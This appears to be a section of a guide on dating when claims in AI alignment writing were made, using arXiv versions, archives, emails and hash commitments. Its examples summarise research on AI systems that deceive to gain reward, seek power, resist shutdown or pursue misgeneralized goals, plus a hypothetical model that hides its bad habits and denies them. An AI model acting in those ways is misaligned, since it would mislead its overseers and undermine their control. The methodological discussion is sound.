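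*Blockchain Can Not Be Used To Verify Replayed Archived Web Pages* (Nelson, Weigle and colleagues, 2018) argued that extending blockchain verification from books to archived web pages would fail. A book is one fixed file, but the public usually can't download the WARC files that hold a capture. People can only hash the page that the replay software builds, and that page keeps changing. On one archived US Fish and Wildlife Service page, the main picture was an eagle at first, a tiger after one reload, and a mountain after another.

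Hashing only a page's main HTML file would miss changes in its other files, while hashing everything would cause constant false alarms. A stored NASA page about carbon dioxide had 201 images, 19 scripts and 3 style sheets, and a difference in any of them would change the combined hash.

Aturban, Nelson and colleagues measured how often a capture changes between replays. They downloaded each of 16,627 captures from 17 archives 39 times over 442 days, and hashed the page with all its parts each time. A capture that replayed identically every time would have only one hash, but 88.45% had more than one, and about one in six had a different hash every time. The causes included scripts that behaved differently on each visit, banners with current information about the archive, and replay software that loaded different copies of embedded parts.

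Todd is right about the original WARC file, and Nelson is right about the page rebuilt from it. A trusted timestamp on the WARC file, made soon after the crawl, would be excellent evidence, but somebody would need access to the file to check it. The rebuilt page's hash normally changes, so a changed hash is no sign of tampering. The hash in the Wayback Machine's list of captures can't rule out tampering either, because an operator who altered a capture could alter the list too.

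To date a claim, it is enough for the sentence and the definitions it depends on to match in copies held by two separate organisations, even if the rest of the page differs. If one archive's capture had been altered, it would differ from the other unless somebody had changed both.

If only one archive has captured the page, a reader can preserve that capture as it is today by saving its source code and asking a second archive to store the page on which the first archive displays it. The second copy can't show that the capture matched the original page, but it will reveal any later change to the capture. It also helps if the capture moves or disappears. In the first 11 months of the hash study, 820 of the captures moved to new addresses that the team had to find by hand, and another 979 vanished when an archive went offline.

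## Comparing the versions of an arXiv paper

arXiv keeps every announced version of a paper and gives a time for each, which avoids the usual problem with web archives, that nobody saved the page in the right week. Mistakes come from pairing one version's date with another version's text, which is easy to do because a paper keeps the same identifier each time it is revised.

### What the date stamp records

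arXiv's help page *Submission Version Availability* defines a paper's date stamp as the time when the submitter clicks "Submit article". The paper becomes public later, after automated and human checks. If those checks put a paper on hold, according to *Submission Status*, it may wait several days.

The arXiv record of Ngo (2022), *The alignment problem from a deep learning perspective*, shows the delay. The first version is stamped 30 August 2022, 02:12 UTC, but the paper's identifier begins with 2209, for September 2022. arXiv assigns the identifier when it makes a paper public, so nobody could have read this one there in August.

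The delay matters most when the result, rather than the claim, is on arXiv. Suppose the laboratory submitted its preprint about Corvid-2 on 27 May and arXiv held it until 1 June. A forum post from 29 May is later than the stamp, but its author could not have read the preprint. Treating the stamp as the day the result became public would wrongly deny the author credit. The stamp is still useful for the earlier cut-off, $c_1$, because the team knew its result by 27 May.

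A paper's submission history lists only submission timestamps, not the announcement date. The identifier gives the month of the announcement, and arXiv's daily email for the subject area gives the day, if somebody kept a copy.

An arXiv stamp can be earlier than some of the text, because the author can still edit the paper between the stamp and the announcement. *To replace an article* explains that edits on the same day before 14:00 US Eastern Time get no new stamp and cause no delay. Edits after 14:00 but before the announcement also get no new stamp, but they do delay the paper. For this purpose, arXiv counts the period from 14:00 on Friday to 14:00 on Monday as one day.

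Suppose Ines had put her claim in an arXiv paper and submitted it at 15:00 Eastern Time on Friday, 30 May 2025. The laboratory's preprint appears on Sunday. She reads it, changes "may" to "will" in her paper, and resubmits on Monday morning. According to the help page, her paper would appear with Friday's timestamp even though it included Monday's edit, and the version history would not show the change.

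So if $s$ is the stamp and $p$ is the time of the announcement, the only certain limit on the time of the wording, $w$, is

$$w \le p.$$

A claim in an arXiv paper was usually written no later than the version's submission stamp, because most authors don't change a paper while it waits to be made public. But if the cut-off falls between the stamp and the version's public release, the stamp alone can't prove that the claim came first. This rarely matters when the claim and the result are months apart.

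### What can change after the announcement

Authors can't change or delete a version once arXiv has announced it. Even a one-letter correction requires a new version, so arXiv has no equivalent of the small "patches" that LessWrong's 2019 design left out of the displayed history. Withdrawing a paper creates a new version without a text, and the earlier versions stay available.

The same rule covers the title, the abstract and the comments field, where authors often note the number of pages or the conference that accepted the paper. arXiv explains that a change made without a new version would carry the old version's date, which would be "open to abuse". It makes exceptions for the journal reference, the DOI (a permanent identifier for a publication) and the report number. A 2021 version can therefore have a journal reference from 2023 even though its text has not changed.

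arXiv leaves versions after the fifth out of its daily emails. Their dates are just as reliable, but fewer people learn about them. A sentence that first appears in v6 is less likely to have drawn comments at the time, so a lack of objections to it means little.

The date printed inside a PDF can make a claim look more recent than it is. LaTeX, the typesetting system behind many arXiv papers, has a command called `\today` that prints the current date. arXiv doesn't keep the PDFs of such papers for long and regenerates them from the author's source files on request, so the command prints the day of processing, as *Why Does My Paper Give the Wrong Date?* explains. Someone who opens a 2021 paper today may find this month's date under the title. arXiv considers the stamp in the left margin definitive. A date that the author typed, like "April 2021" on Carlsmith's report, doesn't change, but the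 author is the only source for it.

Because arXiv rebuilds the PDFs, the hash of a downloaded PDF may change even when the paper has not. The source files, which arXiv also offers for download, are better to hash.

One identifier can also cover more than one work. If authors split a long paper, arXiv's practice is to post one of the shorter papers as a new version under the old identifier and give the rest new identifiers, so a paragraph from 2020 may appear in a paper that seems to date from 2022. If authors merge two papers, the combined text replaces one of them, and they withdraw the other with a note pointing to the merged paper, so the first version of a claim may be under the withdrawn identifier. A translation also counts as a new version, so an English sentence may have been written years after the original.

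### Finding the first version that contains the sentence

The address of a paper's abstract page normally leads to the latest version. To open an older one, the reader adds "v" and the version number to the end of the identifier, as in `YYMM.NNNNNv1`, and opens the PDF for that version. The stamp in the PDF's margin includes the version number, so the reader can check that the right file has opened.

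The next step is to search each PDF for the sentence, starting with v1. PDFs break words across lines and sometimes join letters, which can make a search for a long sentence fail, so a fragment of three or four words works better. If no fragment turns up, it is worth reading the passage where the sentence should be. The source files are easier to search, and a text-comparison program can list every difference between the sources of two versions.

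The claim was written no later than the date of the first version that contains both it and any definition it depends on. As with a forum's revision log, the sentence's absence from an earlier version doesn't show that the claim was written after that version.

Many authors leave old drafts and notes in a paper's source files, with a percent sign in front of each line to hide it from the typeset text. A sentence that appears in the v1 source only behind a percent sign had been written by the date of v1, although the author chose not to print it.

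The file sizes in the submission history can help a reader decide which versions to compare first. The first version of Ngo's paper is 48 KB, the second 103 KB, the third 74 KB and the fourth 267 KB, and later versions are all between 275 and 282 KB. The largest changes were therefore probably made by February 2023, when the fourth version appeared. But new figures can make a file much bigger without changing any argument, and replacing "may" with "will" changes a claim but barely changes the size.

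The abstract page is a poor substitute for the PDF. A search engine or library may hold an old copy, and the only sign that it is old is a short phrase under the title. One stored page for *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) reads "last revised 19 Mar 2024 (this version, v6)", although the paper has since reached v8. The first date on that line is 30 August 2022, but the abstract below it is from the 2024 version.

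### Turner's paper on power-seeking

Alex Turner's paper has ten versions, from December 2019 to January 2023. It is about how a reinforcement learning agent, which learns by receiving rewards, would behave if it had found the best possible policy (rule for choosing actions) for its reward function. Some researchers had argued that such agents would seek resources and power whatever their objective, and others had replied that there was no reason for a machine to share this human urge.

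The current version of the paper proves that certain symmetries in an environment are enough to make power-seeking optimal for most reward functions. Seeking power here means keeping a range of options open, and the symmetries exist in many environments where somebody can shut the agent down.

A citation to "Turner 2019" gives the claims in every version the date of v1. But the abstract changed from "prove" in v2 to "suggest" in v3, and the current abstract says "prove" again, about the symmetries. A critic who writes that Turner claimed a proof from the start is right that v1 says "prove", but still has to check what it claimed to prove. Someone who compared only the first and last versions would find "prove" in both and miss the weaker word in v3.

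Paper indexes hide such changes. The Chinese index X-MOL has an entry for Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), *Optimal Farsighted Agents Tend to Seek Power*, an earlier title of the same paper. The entry gives 3 December 2019 as the publication date but lists four authors, a list that first appears in v3. It therefore combines the date of v1 with the author list, and presumably the abstract, of a later version. A reader who relied on it could credit three people with a claim from December 2019 when arXiv's first version does not support that. If the abstract is also from v3, the reader would think that the paper had only ever suggested its conclusion.

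The conference version of *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021) lists a fifth author, Andrew Critch, and its abstract includes the theorem about symmetries. The theorem therefore existed by the NeurIPS conference in December 2021, whatever the arXiv versions show. Dating it any earlier requires checking the arXiv versions posted before the conference.

The two abstracts also differ in their first sentence. In the conference version, agents might seek power in pursuit of "the objectives we specify for them", while the current arXiv abstract has only "their objectives". The arXiv wording leaves open whether an agent's objectives are the ones its designers gave it, which became an important question in later arguments about alignment. It would be a mistake to read that openness back into the published paper. The arXiv wording is also not necessarily newer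 just because it is current, and establishing which came first requires checking the intermediate versions.

A footnote in a stored copy of Turner (2019), *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, states that the paper assumes reward functions "reasonably describe" a trained agent's goals, and that this assumption is sometimes false. The footnote cites a 2022 work by Turner, so in its present form it can't date from 2019 or from the 2021 conference paper. Critics have often objected that a trained system need not want its reward, and a reader who dated the footnote to 2019 would credit Turner with answering them years before he did.

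The caveat could be older than the citation beside it, because authors sometimes cite an unpublished manuscript and update the year when it comes out. The date 2022 therefore applies only to the reference, and dating the caveat requires checking the earlier PDFs.

### How "objective robustness" became "goal misgeneralization"

In May 2021, Jack Koch, Lauro Langosco and colleagues put a paper on arXiv about agents that stay competent in unfamiliar situations but do the wrong thing. For example, an agent might still avoid obstacles skilfully but walk to the wrong place. The researchers first called this an objective robustness failure, then renamed it goal misgeneralization in later versions, which is the name most people now use.

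Two indexes give very different dates for the renamed paper. The Astrophysics Data System (ADS), a large index that also covers computer science papers from arXiv, lists *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) under May 2021. Hugging Face, whose website hosts AI models and lists papers about them, marks it as "Published on Jan 9, 2023". Both show the new title and the same new abstract. ADS seems to have kept the date of the first version, and Hugging Face presumably used the date of a late one.

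The date on ADS suggests that the phrase "goal misgeneralization" is older than a result from December 2021, and the date on Hugging Face suggests that it isn't. Neither date is evidence of when the phrase was written. The comments field in the ADS entry reads "Published in ICML 2022", a sign that the entry's text is not from May 2021. Authors can change that field only by submitting a new version, so at least that line comes from a version submitted after the conference accepted the paper.

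Conference records narrow down when the title changed. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) lists the work in its 2021 programme as *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Langosco di Langosco and Sharkey. The 2022 proceedings list it as *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Langosco Di Langosco, Koch and colleagues. ICML takes place in July, so the team was probably still using the old title in mid-2021 and had certainly adopted the new one by mid-2022. A result from December 2021 falls inside that range, so the conference records alone don't show whether it came before or after the change.

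The new title therefore probably first appeared in an arXiv version submitted between the two conferences. The submission history shows which versions date from that period. Their full text and titles are both worth searching, because authors often try out a new term in the body of a paper before renaming the paper.

The abstracts also changed in smaller ways:

| | ICML 2021 | ICML 2022 | Current arXiv abstract |
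|---|---|---|---|
| Name of the problem | Objective robustness failures | Goal misgeneralization | Goal misgeneralization |
| Type of failure | "robustness failure" | "robustness failure" | "generalization failure" |
| What the agent pursues | "the wrong objective" | "the wrong goal" | "the wrong goal" |
| What the authors provide | "first explicit empirical demonstrations" | "first explicit empirical demonstrations" | "first empirical demonstrations" |

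The 2022 proceedings have the new name but keep two phrases from the old abstract, while the arXiv abstract has dropped both. This suggests that the arXiv wording is the latest of the three, which fits the date on Hugging Face. The arXiv abstract also says that the authors "formalize this distinction between capability and goal generalization", a sentence the proceedings don't have in the same place. Anyone who trusts the ADS date would credit the authors with announcing a formal definition in May 2021.

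The idea is older than the name. The 2021 abstract already describes an agent that "retains its capabilities out-of-distribution" (in situations unlike its training) "yet pursues the wrong objective". This is enough to date the claim that such failures can happen to 2021, but the 2021 record counts against dating the term that early. It is easy to get this wrong from a reference list. Pablo Stafforini's online bibliography, for example, has an entry for Langosco (2021), *Goal misgeneralization in deep reinforcement learning*. This is an ordinary citation of the arXiv paper, but it attaches the later name to the earlier year.

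A second paper with almost the same title, *Goal Misgeneralization*, first appeared on arXiv on 4 October 2022. It stresses that a system may pursue an undesired goal even when its designers specified the right one. The 2021 abstract doesn't include that point, but the body of the paper may, and v1 is the place to check. Somebody who knows the later definition may read it into the earlier paper, particularly if an index has already put the modern term in the earlier paper's title.

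### Ngo's alignment paper

Richard Ngo argues in his paper that AI systems trained with current methods could come to pursue goals that conflict with human interests. He was the only author of v1. By 2023 he had two co-authors, Lawrence Chan and Sören Mindermann, and the paper has kept changing:

| Version | Date stamp |
|---|---|
| v1 | 30 August 2022 |
| v2 | 14 December 2022 |
| v3 | 16 December 2022 |
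| v4 | 22 February 2023 |
| v5 | 1 September 2023 |
| v6 | 19 March 2024 |
| v7 | 3 March 2025 |
| v8 | 4 May 2025 |

The abstract of v6 contains the sentence "We review emerging evidence for these properties." The properties are acting deceptively to get more reward, learning misaligned goals that carry over to new situations, and pursuing those goals by seeking power. A reader who cites "Ngo et al. 2022" for this sentence would conclude that the authors already saw evidence for all three in 2022.

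Stafforini's bibliography has an entry for Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), *The alignment problem from a deep learning perspective*, with an abstract that matches v3, the last version of 2022. That abstract ends with a brief review of "research directions" and doesn't mention a review of evidence. The sentence about evidence therefore first appeared in v4, v5 or v6, between February 2023 and March 2024.

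A review of evidence can't count as a prediction of the results it reviews. But the argument that the evidence is meant to support is older. The abstract of v3, which was on arXiv before any result from 2023, already contained the warning that such systems "could learn to act deceptively to receive higher reward". The current abstract therefore has a single date but contains both a claim that predates the evidence and, a few lines away, a statement written after the evidence was known.

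*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) also changed the wording of its older claim slightly. The abstract that matches v3 describes goals that generalize beyond the systems' "training distributions", while the copy of v5 says "fine-tuning distributions". Fine-tuning is a later, usually much smaller stage of training, in which developers adjust a model that has already learned from a large body of data. An experiment in which a lightly fine-tuned model misbehaves in unrelated situations would fit the v5 wording better. That wording first appeared in v4 or v5, so a result from early 2023 might have come before or after it, and the reader would need to check v4.

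The paper's opening changed too. The same copy of v5 says that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people across most tasks, may surpass humans at many critical tasks "in coming decades". The abstract page for v6 has "in coming years or decades". Using the later wording to show how soon Ngo expected AGI in 2022 would make his forecast look more urgent than it was. However, the v5 text comes from the PDF and the v6 text from the abstract page, and the two don't always match, so comparing two PDFs would be safer.

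An earlier text exists outside arXiv. A mirror of the Effective Altruism Forum dates a post by richard_ngo (2022), *The alignment problem from a deep learning perspective*, to 11 August 2022, 19 days before the stamp on v1. Its opening is less cautious than the later abstracts. In the post, unless substantial action is taken to prevent it, AGIs "will likely" use their intelligence to pursue very undesirable goals, whereas by v3 they "could learn to" pursue such goals. If AGI arrived and turned out to be benign, a sceptic could hold the first wording against him as a forecast, but the second would be hard to refute that way.

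The forum post is dated slightly earlier than v1, but Ngo could have edited it later, whereas nobody can change v1. If a sentence is in both, it existed by the time arXiv announced v1, and very probably by 11 August. For example, the forum page for *The alignment problem from a deep learning perspective* uses the phrase "goal misgeneralization problem". If v1 has the phrase too, Ngo was using it in public at least a month before the October paper with "goal misgeneralization" in its title.

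People who discuss a paper can help later readers by stating which version they mean. 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation with a podcast, introduced an interview with Ngo by describing his "new paper from August" and noting in brackets that a December 2022 version was now available. A listener can tell that the interview concerned the August text, and that the speakers were probably not referring to any sentence found only in the December version.

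### Conference versions and OpenReview

If a quotation doesn't appear in any arXiv version, it may come from the conference version. For example, the abstract of the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) version of *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2024) describes the work as a "position paper" about "hypothetical AGI systems". The abstract of arXiv v6, from two months before the conference, starts differently and is more direct. The conference version has a fixed place in the proceedings, but they normally give only a year, so it often provides little help in ordering events within that year.

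OpenReview can fill some of these gaps. Many machine-learning conferences use this website to collect submissions and run peer review, and ICLR makes both the submissions and the reviews public. A paper's page usually shows when it was first submitted and when its record was last modified, and may link to a list of revisions. The site's API gives more exact times. As with a LessWrong post, the creation date belongs to the record, and the PDF now attached may be newer, so the reader should look for the file uploaded before the cut-off.

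This could narrow the range of possible dates for the phrase "years or decades" in Ngo's paper. ICLR 2024 took submissions in September 2023, shortly after v5 and about half a year before v6. If OpenReview still has the submitted PDF and it contains the phrase, the latest possible date moves back from March 2024 to September 2023.

A review that quotes a sentence can help date it, just as a forum comment can. Reviews can also show why a sentence was added. If a reviewer complains in November that a paper offers no evidence, and the authors reply that they have added a section of evidence, that section was written after the review. Conferences differ in how much of this they publish, and some never show rejected papers. If ICML rejected a paper in 2021 and another conference accepted it in 2023, the record of the 2021 submission may be open only to the authors and the organisers.

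## Judging the date of private documents and internal writing published later

A rejected conference paper may have had several readers even though outsiders can't open it. Much alignment writing is also available to only a few readers, because people circulate drafts for comment, laboratories keep internal memos, and some organisations choose not to publish.

A private draft sometimes leaves traces with people other than its author, as Ines's April email did with her two colleagues, and those traces can date the wording almost as well as a public page. Internal writing published years later is harder to judge, since often the only evidence for its date is what the author or publisher says. A bare recollection that "we knew this then" is the weakest evidence. It may be honest and correct about the idea, but it can't date a wording because there is no text.

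### Document histories and file dates

Online editors such as Google Docs keep earlier versions of a document, timestamped by the company's servers. If the version from 20 April contains Ines's sentence, she had written it by then, whatever she did to the document in September. Someone who can only view a document usually can't open its history, so outsiders tend to get a screenshot, which is easy to fake. Giving editing rights to somebody with no stake in the matter is better, because that person can open the history directly. Copying a document starts a new history, so an old text can look new.

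File metadata, the dates that a computer stores with a file, is much weaker. This command on a Mac or Linux machine gives a memo a modification date of 1 November 2017:

```
touch -t 201711010900 memo.txt
```

Metadata can be wrong even when nobody has tampered with the file, because copying or downloading a file often resets one of its dates. Metadata is more useful for catching errors than for proving priority. If a memo dated 2017 was last saved by a program released in 2021, somebody saved it in 2021 or later and may have changed the text.

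Git, the system most programmers use to record changes to code, takes the date of each saved change from the author's own computer, so a date of 2019 in a Git history proves little by itself. A hosting service's record of when it received the change is better evidence.

### Emails that a mail server signed

Many mail servers sign outgoing messages with a system called DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail). Its purpose is to stop forgers from sending mail in another domain's name, but the signatures stay in stored messages and can help to authenticate them years later. Suppose Ines emails her draft from a university address:

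1. The university's server hashes the body of the message, including any attachment.
2. It combines this hash with selected header lines, usually including the sender, subject and date, and signs the result with a private key.
3. It adds the signature to the message, with the name of the domain and a label for the key.
4. Anyone who has the complete message can look up the matching public key in the domain's public records and check the signature.

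If the check succeeds, nobody has changed the signed text since the server signed it, except perhaps its spacing. This is excellent evidence of the wording. The evidence for the date is slightly weaker, because Ines's mail program writes the date line and the server may sign it without checking it. Some signatures also include a time added by the server.

Who controls the key also matters. A university has no reason to backdate a message for Ines, but if she runs her own domain, she can sign a message today with any date she likes. A colleague's signed reply that quotes her draft avoids this problem, since she doesn't control the colleague's server or what the colleague writes.

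Many old emails can't pass the check. A screenshot or an ordinary forward loses the original signature, and a mailing list that adds a footer usually breaks it. Domain owners also replace their keys and remove the old public ones, so a reader then needs a reliable saved copy. Some cryptographers have urged mail providers to publish their old private keys, so that thieves can't prove stolen email is genuine. Once a provider does this, anybody can forge a signature with those keys.

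Most DKIM signatures use RSA, which a sufficiently powerful quantum computer could break. Someone could then forge an email "from 2021" with a valid signature. In *AI #197*, the newsletter writer Zvi mentions that the US government and several large technology companies are urging a rapid move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist such computers, though he had not yet worked out the details. Anyone who expects to rely on an old email should therefore check it now and put a trustworthy timestamp on the complete message together with the public key.

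### What acknowledgements and recipients can confirm

An acknowledgement in a dated paper, such as "we thank Ines for sharing her draft", shows that a draft existed but not what it said. The same is true of a citation of an "unpublished manuscript", unless it quotes the manuscript. A quotation dates the quoted words just as a forum comment would.

Recipients should look for their own copy before seeing the published version. If Ines first shows them the sentence and asks whether they remember it, they are likely to say yes, and they will no longer be able to recall the April draft without that influence. Testimony is more reliable when two recipients answer separately without having discussed it, and when it comes from someone who disagrees with Ines rather than a friend. Without a copy, even a very good witness can usually confirm only the topic and general argument.

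### The 2021 MIRI conversations

In late 2021, people at MIRI and other alignment researchers argued about AI risk in private chats and emails, and later published the logs. The last log is a discussion between Rohin Shah and Eliezer Yudkowsky. Part of it is an email exchange about a summary Shah was drafting for the Alignment Newsletter, his newsletter on new research. The log gives a time for each message and a date for each email.

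Outsiders can't check these times against the original messages. They can check some of the text, because the log includes extracts from a public discussion between Yudkowsky and Ngo, and Shah published a revised version of his summary. The participants also disagreed with one another, so anyone the log misquoted had a reason to complain. The stated days are therefore probably right, but the public evidence alone shows only that the private messages existed by early 2022, when the log was published.

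The log isn't in chronological order. A chat message from 25 November comes before emails from 6 November, and the log splits Shah's email of 6 November into pieces, with replies from 6 and 8 November between them. A reader who applies the date at the top of the exchange to all of it can easily misdate words written two days later.

The emails also show that a well-dated document can contain a misattributed claim. Shah wrote in his draft that Yudkowsky predicted catastrophe "unless we find a way to constrain the goals towards which plans are aimed". Yudkowsky replied that this was not how he divided up the problem, and suggested saying that we should expect catastrophe "by default". He also asked Shah not to call the argument his "main argument", because he had tailored it to Ngo's questions.

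Ngo had a similar complaint. Shah wrote in the draft that Ngo might say narrow AI systems could save the world but couldn't destroy it, because people would carry out only the plans that saved it. Ngo replied the same day, "I don't endorse this", and added that plenty of people would be willing to use such systems destructively. If only Shah's first email survived, a valid DKIM signature would prove that Shah wrote those words on 6 November, but a reader might credit Ngo with a position he had rejected.

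Publishing the replies along with the draft prevents that mistake. The log marks cuts with "[...]", and in this exchange the marks come before passages that Yudkowsky quotes from Shah's email, which the reader can see anyway. But the log doesn't show which other conversations the participants left out. It is therefore good evidence that somebody made an argument, but an argument's absence from the log is poor evidence that the person never made it.

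### MIRI's private research

In 2018 MIRI announced that it would keep most of its new research private by default. Outsiders can verify that this policy existed, but they cannot use it to establish the wording or date of any particular result.

MIRI's nondisclosure policy makes the lack of a publication weaker evidence that the team didn't know something. If a MIRI researcher says that the team already knew about some failure in 2019, a critic can't object that they would have published it. This makes the recollection more believable than it would be from an organisation that published everything, whether it is accurate or mistaken.

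Selective release is the larger problem. Suppose an organisation has 50 private memos, each making a different claim, and each claim has a 5% chance of matching later results by luck. Treating the matches as independent, the chance that at least one memo looks prescient is

$$1 - 0.95^{50} \approx 0.92.$$

The organisation could then publish that memo with a genuine date. These numbers are invented, and nothing suggests MIRI has done this. But before giving much weight to a released memo, a reader should ask how many other memos exist and how the organisation chose this one.

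### Amodei's essay on scaling

Dario Amodei, now head of the AI company Anthropic, wrote an internal essay called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis" when he was a researcher at OpenAI. He argued that intelligent behaviour comes mostly from a large amount of computation and a suitable training process, and much less from researchers' elaborate methods. The essay stayed inside OpenAI until the journalist Kevin Roose published the first 10 of its more than 25 pages in *The Essay That Started the AI Race*.

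Roose dates the essay to 2017, "just before GPT-1", the first of OpenAI's GPT language models. In February 2026 Amodei told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, that he had held the hypothesis since 2017, but also that "When I wrote it GPT-1 had just come out." OpenAI announced GPT-1 on 11 June 2018, according to a copy of the announcement on Longterm Wiki, so the essay can't have been written both in 2017 and just after GPT-1 came out.

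Amodei may have meant that GPT-1 had come out inside the company. Later in the interview he says that Alec Radford, who developed the model, was working on it in 2017. If so, somebody who had seen early results could have written the essay in 2017.

In an earlier interview with Patel, *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO) — The hidden pattern behind every AI breakthrough*, Amodei said that he formed his view of scaling gradually between 2014 and 2017, and that GPT-1 was what "really solidified and convinced" him about language. GPT-1 may therefore be part of the evidence behind the essay. To credit the essay with predicting GPT-1's success, one would have to show that he wrote the relevant words before he saw the results.

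Whether the essay dates from 2017 or 2018 doesn't matter when comparing it with a 2020 result such as GPT-3. Several early OpenAI employees told Roose that the essay had reshaped their thinking, and he credits it with leading OpenAI to scale up its language models, which produced GPT-2 and GPT-3. This is fairly good evidence that an essay with that argument was circulating well before GPT-3. It is weaker evidence that any particular sentence was in the essay by then, because the employees were describing its effect on them and Roose's article doesn't explain how he dated his copy. The published pages might help establish an earliest possible date if they mention a system or paper whose date is known.

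Amodei's recollection of the contents also differs from the text. He told Patel that he thought he had listed seven factors. Here they are beside a passage that Roose quotes, in which Amodei compares training an AI to growing a snowflake:

| Factor, as Amodei recalled it in 2026 | Nearest words in the snowflake passage |
|---|---|
| Raw compute | "enough raw material (compute)" |
| Quantity of data | "quantity of experience", perhaps |
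| Quality and breadth of data | None |
| Length of training | "wait for long enough" |
| An objective that can scale | "training target" |
| Normalization or conditioning (two factors) | "normalization, shape" |
| Not in the recalled list | "a large enough chamber (parameters)" |

The passage may not be the list he had in mind, and Roose also quotes a sentence that mentions "a rich environment". Still, the interview alone doesn't show that Amodei wrote in 2017 that training data must come from a broad distribution. Anyone crediting him with that claim should find it in the essay.

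The omitted pages matter even more for alignment. Roose left them out because they are dense and technical, and says that in them Amodei mainly argues that various AI safety researchers' approaches are wrong. Those arguments may or may not have proved correct. The published part is mostly about scaling, where later results favoured Amodei, so a track record based on it alone could make his judgment look better than the full document would.

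Roose also writes that Amodei's essay came "a few years" before Rich Sutton's "The Bitter Lesson", which Sutton published in March 2019. The gap is about 15 months if Amodei wrote his essay at the end of 2017, and about nine months if he wrote it just after the GPT-1 announcement.

### OpenAI's emails and other disclosed records

Emails between OpenAI's founders became public through Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company and through OpenAI's posts giving its side of the dispute. A court exhibit has advantages over a document on its author's website as evidence of date and wording. The court records when it received the exhibit, somebody may have to vouch for it under oath, and the opposing side often has its own copy of an email and would gain by exposing an alteration.

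A court filing date shows only the latest date a document could have been written. If an email dated 2017 is filed in 2024, the 2017 date depends on the email's headers, on witnesses, or on neither side disputing it. If the sender and recipient have since become opponents, their agreement on the date is strong evidence.

Lawyers choose exhibits to win a case, so they may file only one message from a long thread or black out parts of messages. The opposing side can correct an omission that hurts its case, but neither side has much reason to add an email about alignment that has no bearing on who controls the company.

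A party's summary of its documents deserves less weight than the documents. In its timeline of the dispute, OpenAI states that by early 2017 its research had led it to realise that building AGI would require billions of dollars of compute. This is a later description of what OpenAI used to think, and it supports the company's explanation of why it needed a for-profit arm. It remains a recollection rather than a documented early forecast until somebody matches it to an email from early 2017 that makes the same claim.

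Readers can also infer too much from what an archive lacks. In a LessWrong discussion of the OpenAI emails, one participant argued that leaders like these never carefully discuss what their plans will lead to, because no such discussion appears in the leaked minutes and messages of people in similar positions. Another replied that Musk and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had both read *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom's book about AI risk, and that Altman had published reflective blog posts on AGI in 2015. People also discuss important matters in person, and a lawsuit reveals only some of what they wrote down.

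Private writing also becomes public through journalists. Tech Brew reports that an April 2026 New Yorker investigation of OpenAI drew on memos compiled by Ilya Sutskever, the company's former chief scientist, and on more than 200 pages of Amodei's notes. Notes written at the time are better evidence than memories, but here both the sources and the reporters selected the material. A quoted line can support a claim about what somebody wrote if the date of that page is secure, but it can't show how the rest of the notes would change the writer's record.

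### Making a hash commitment

An author who expects a dispute can avoid most of these problems by committing to a text in advance. Ines could save the following as a plain text file called claim.txt:

```
If anyone trains Corvid-2 to hide one bad habit,
it will hide others as well.
"Hide" means: deny the habit when asked about it.
Random string: 9c41e07b5d2f8a6613be70d4f25ac98e
```

She then hashes the file:

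```
shasum -a 256 claim.txt
```

She publishes the hash now and the file after the laboratory releases its result, so that readers can run the same command and compare.

In symbols, if $m$ is the claim with its definitions and $r$ is the random string, she publishes

$$h = \mathrm{SHA256}(m \,\|\, r),$$

where $\|$ means joining one text to the other. The random string keeps others from guessing the claim, because 32 hexadecimal characters have $2^{128}$ possible values, far too many to try.

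An author who hashes a file to establish its date has to keep the file exactly as it was, since any change to it changes the hash. Nelson and colleagues point out that checks of this kind work only when it is clear what to hash, as it is with a text file or a saved PDF. Exporting a shared online document twice may produce two slightly different files, so the author should hash one exported copy and keep it.

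A writer who publishes a hash of a private document to prove its date later should use a current function such as SHA-256. Researchers can produce different files with the same hash under the older functions MD5 and SHA-1, so a writer who used either could have prepared two texts for one hash.

Finally, the hash also needs a reliable date. If Ines posts it in a LessWrong comment, she can edit the comment after the result is known and substitute the hash of a better prediction. A reply that quotes the hash would help, as would a web archive capture.

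### Anchoring the hash in Bitcoin

OpenTimestamps, the system Peter Todd used on the Internet Archive's files, relies on Bitcoin to provide a date that doesn't depend on any one website. Bitcoin stores its transactions in a chain of blocks, each containing the hash of the one before. Changing an old block would mean redoing the enormous amount of computation behind it and every later block.

Putting a separate transaction on the chain for every document would be expensive, so OpenTimestamps combines many hashes into one. Suppose four people submit hashes $h_1$ to $h_4$ at about the same time, and Ines's is $h_1$. Writing $H$ for the hash function, a server computes

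$$h_{12} = H(h_1 \,\|\, h_2), \qquad h_{34} = H(h_3 \,\|\, h_4), \qquad R = H(h_{12} \,\|\, h_{34}),$$

and puts only $R$ in a Bitcoin transaction. To show that her hash went into $R$, Ines needs $h_2$ and $h_{34}$. A reader starts with her file, computes $h_1$, combines it with those two values in order, and checks that the result is $R$. This structure is called a Merkle tree. The number of extra values grows very slowly, and for a million hashes it is about 20, because $2^{20}$ is slightly more than a million.

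The transaction's place in its block works in much the same way, so one small proof file can link Ines's text to a particular block. With the OpenTimestamps program installed, the commands are:

```
ots stamp claim.txt
ots upgrade claim.txt.ots
ots verify claim.txt.ots
```

The first command sends a hash derived from the file, but not the text, to public servers. The second, which Ines runs some hours later, completes the proof once the transaction is in a block. The third checks the proof against a copy of the blockchain. After the second command, the proof no longer depends on the servers, but Ines has to keep both the proof file and the original file.

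The miner who produces a block sets its time, which Bitcoin's rules allow to be up to about two hours in the future. This is accurate enough unless the claim and result are only hours apart. Like other copies, the block gives a latest possible date for the text. It doesn't show who wrote the text, because Ines could have timestamped a colleague's draft.

### Many sealed predictions, one revealed

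The main weakness of a hash commitment is that nobody can see how many others the author made. Someone who wants to appear to have predicted the answers to ten yes-or-no questions could write a file for each of the $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ possible sets of answers, commit to all of them, and reveal only the correct one after the results are known. The hash and the date would be genuine, but the perfect score would not be evidence of foresight.

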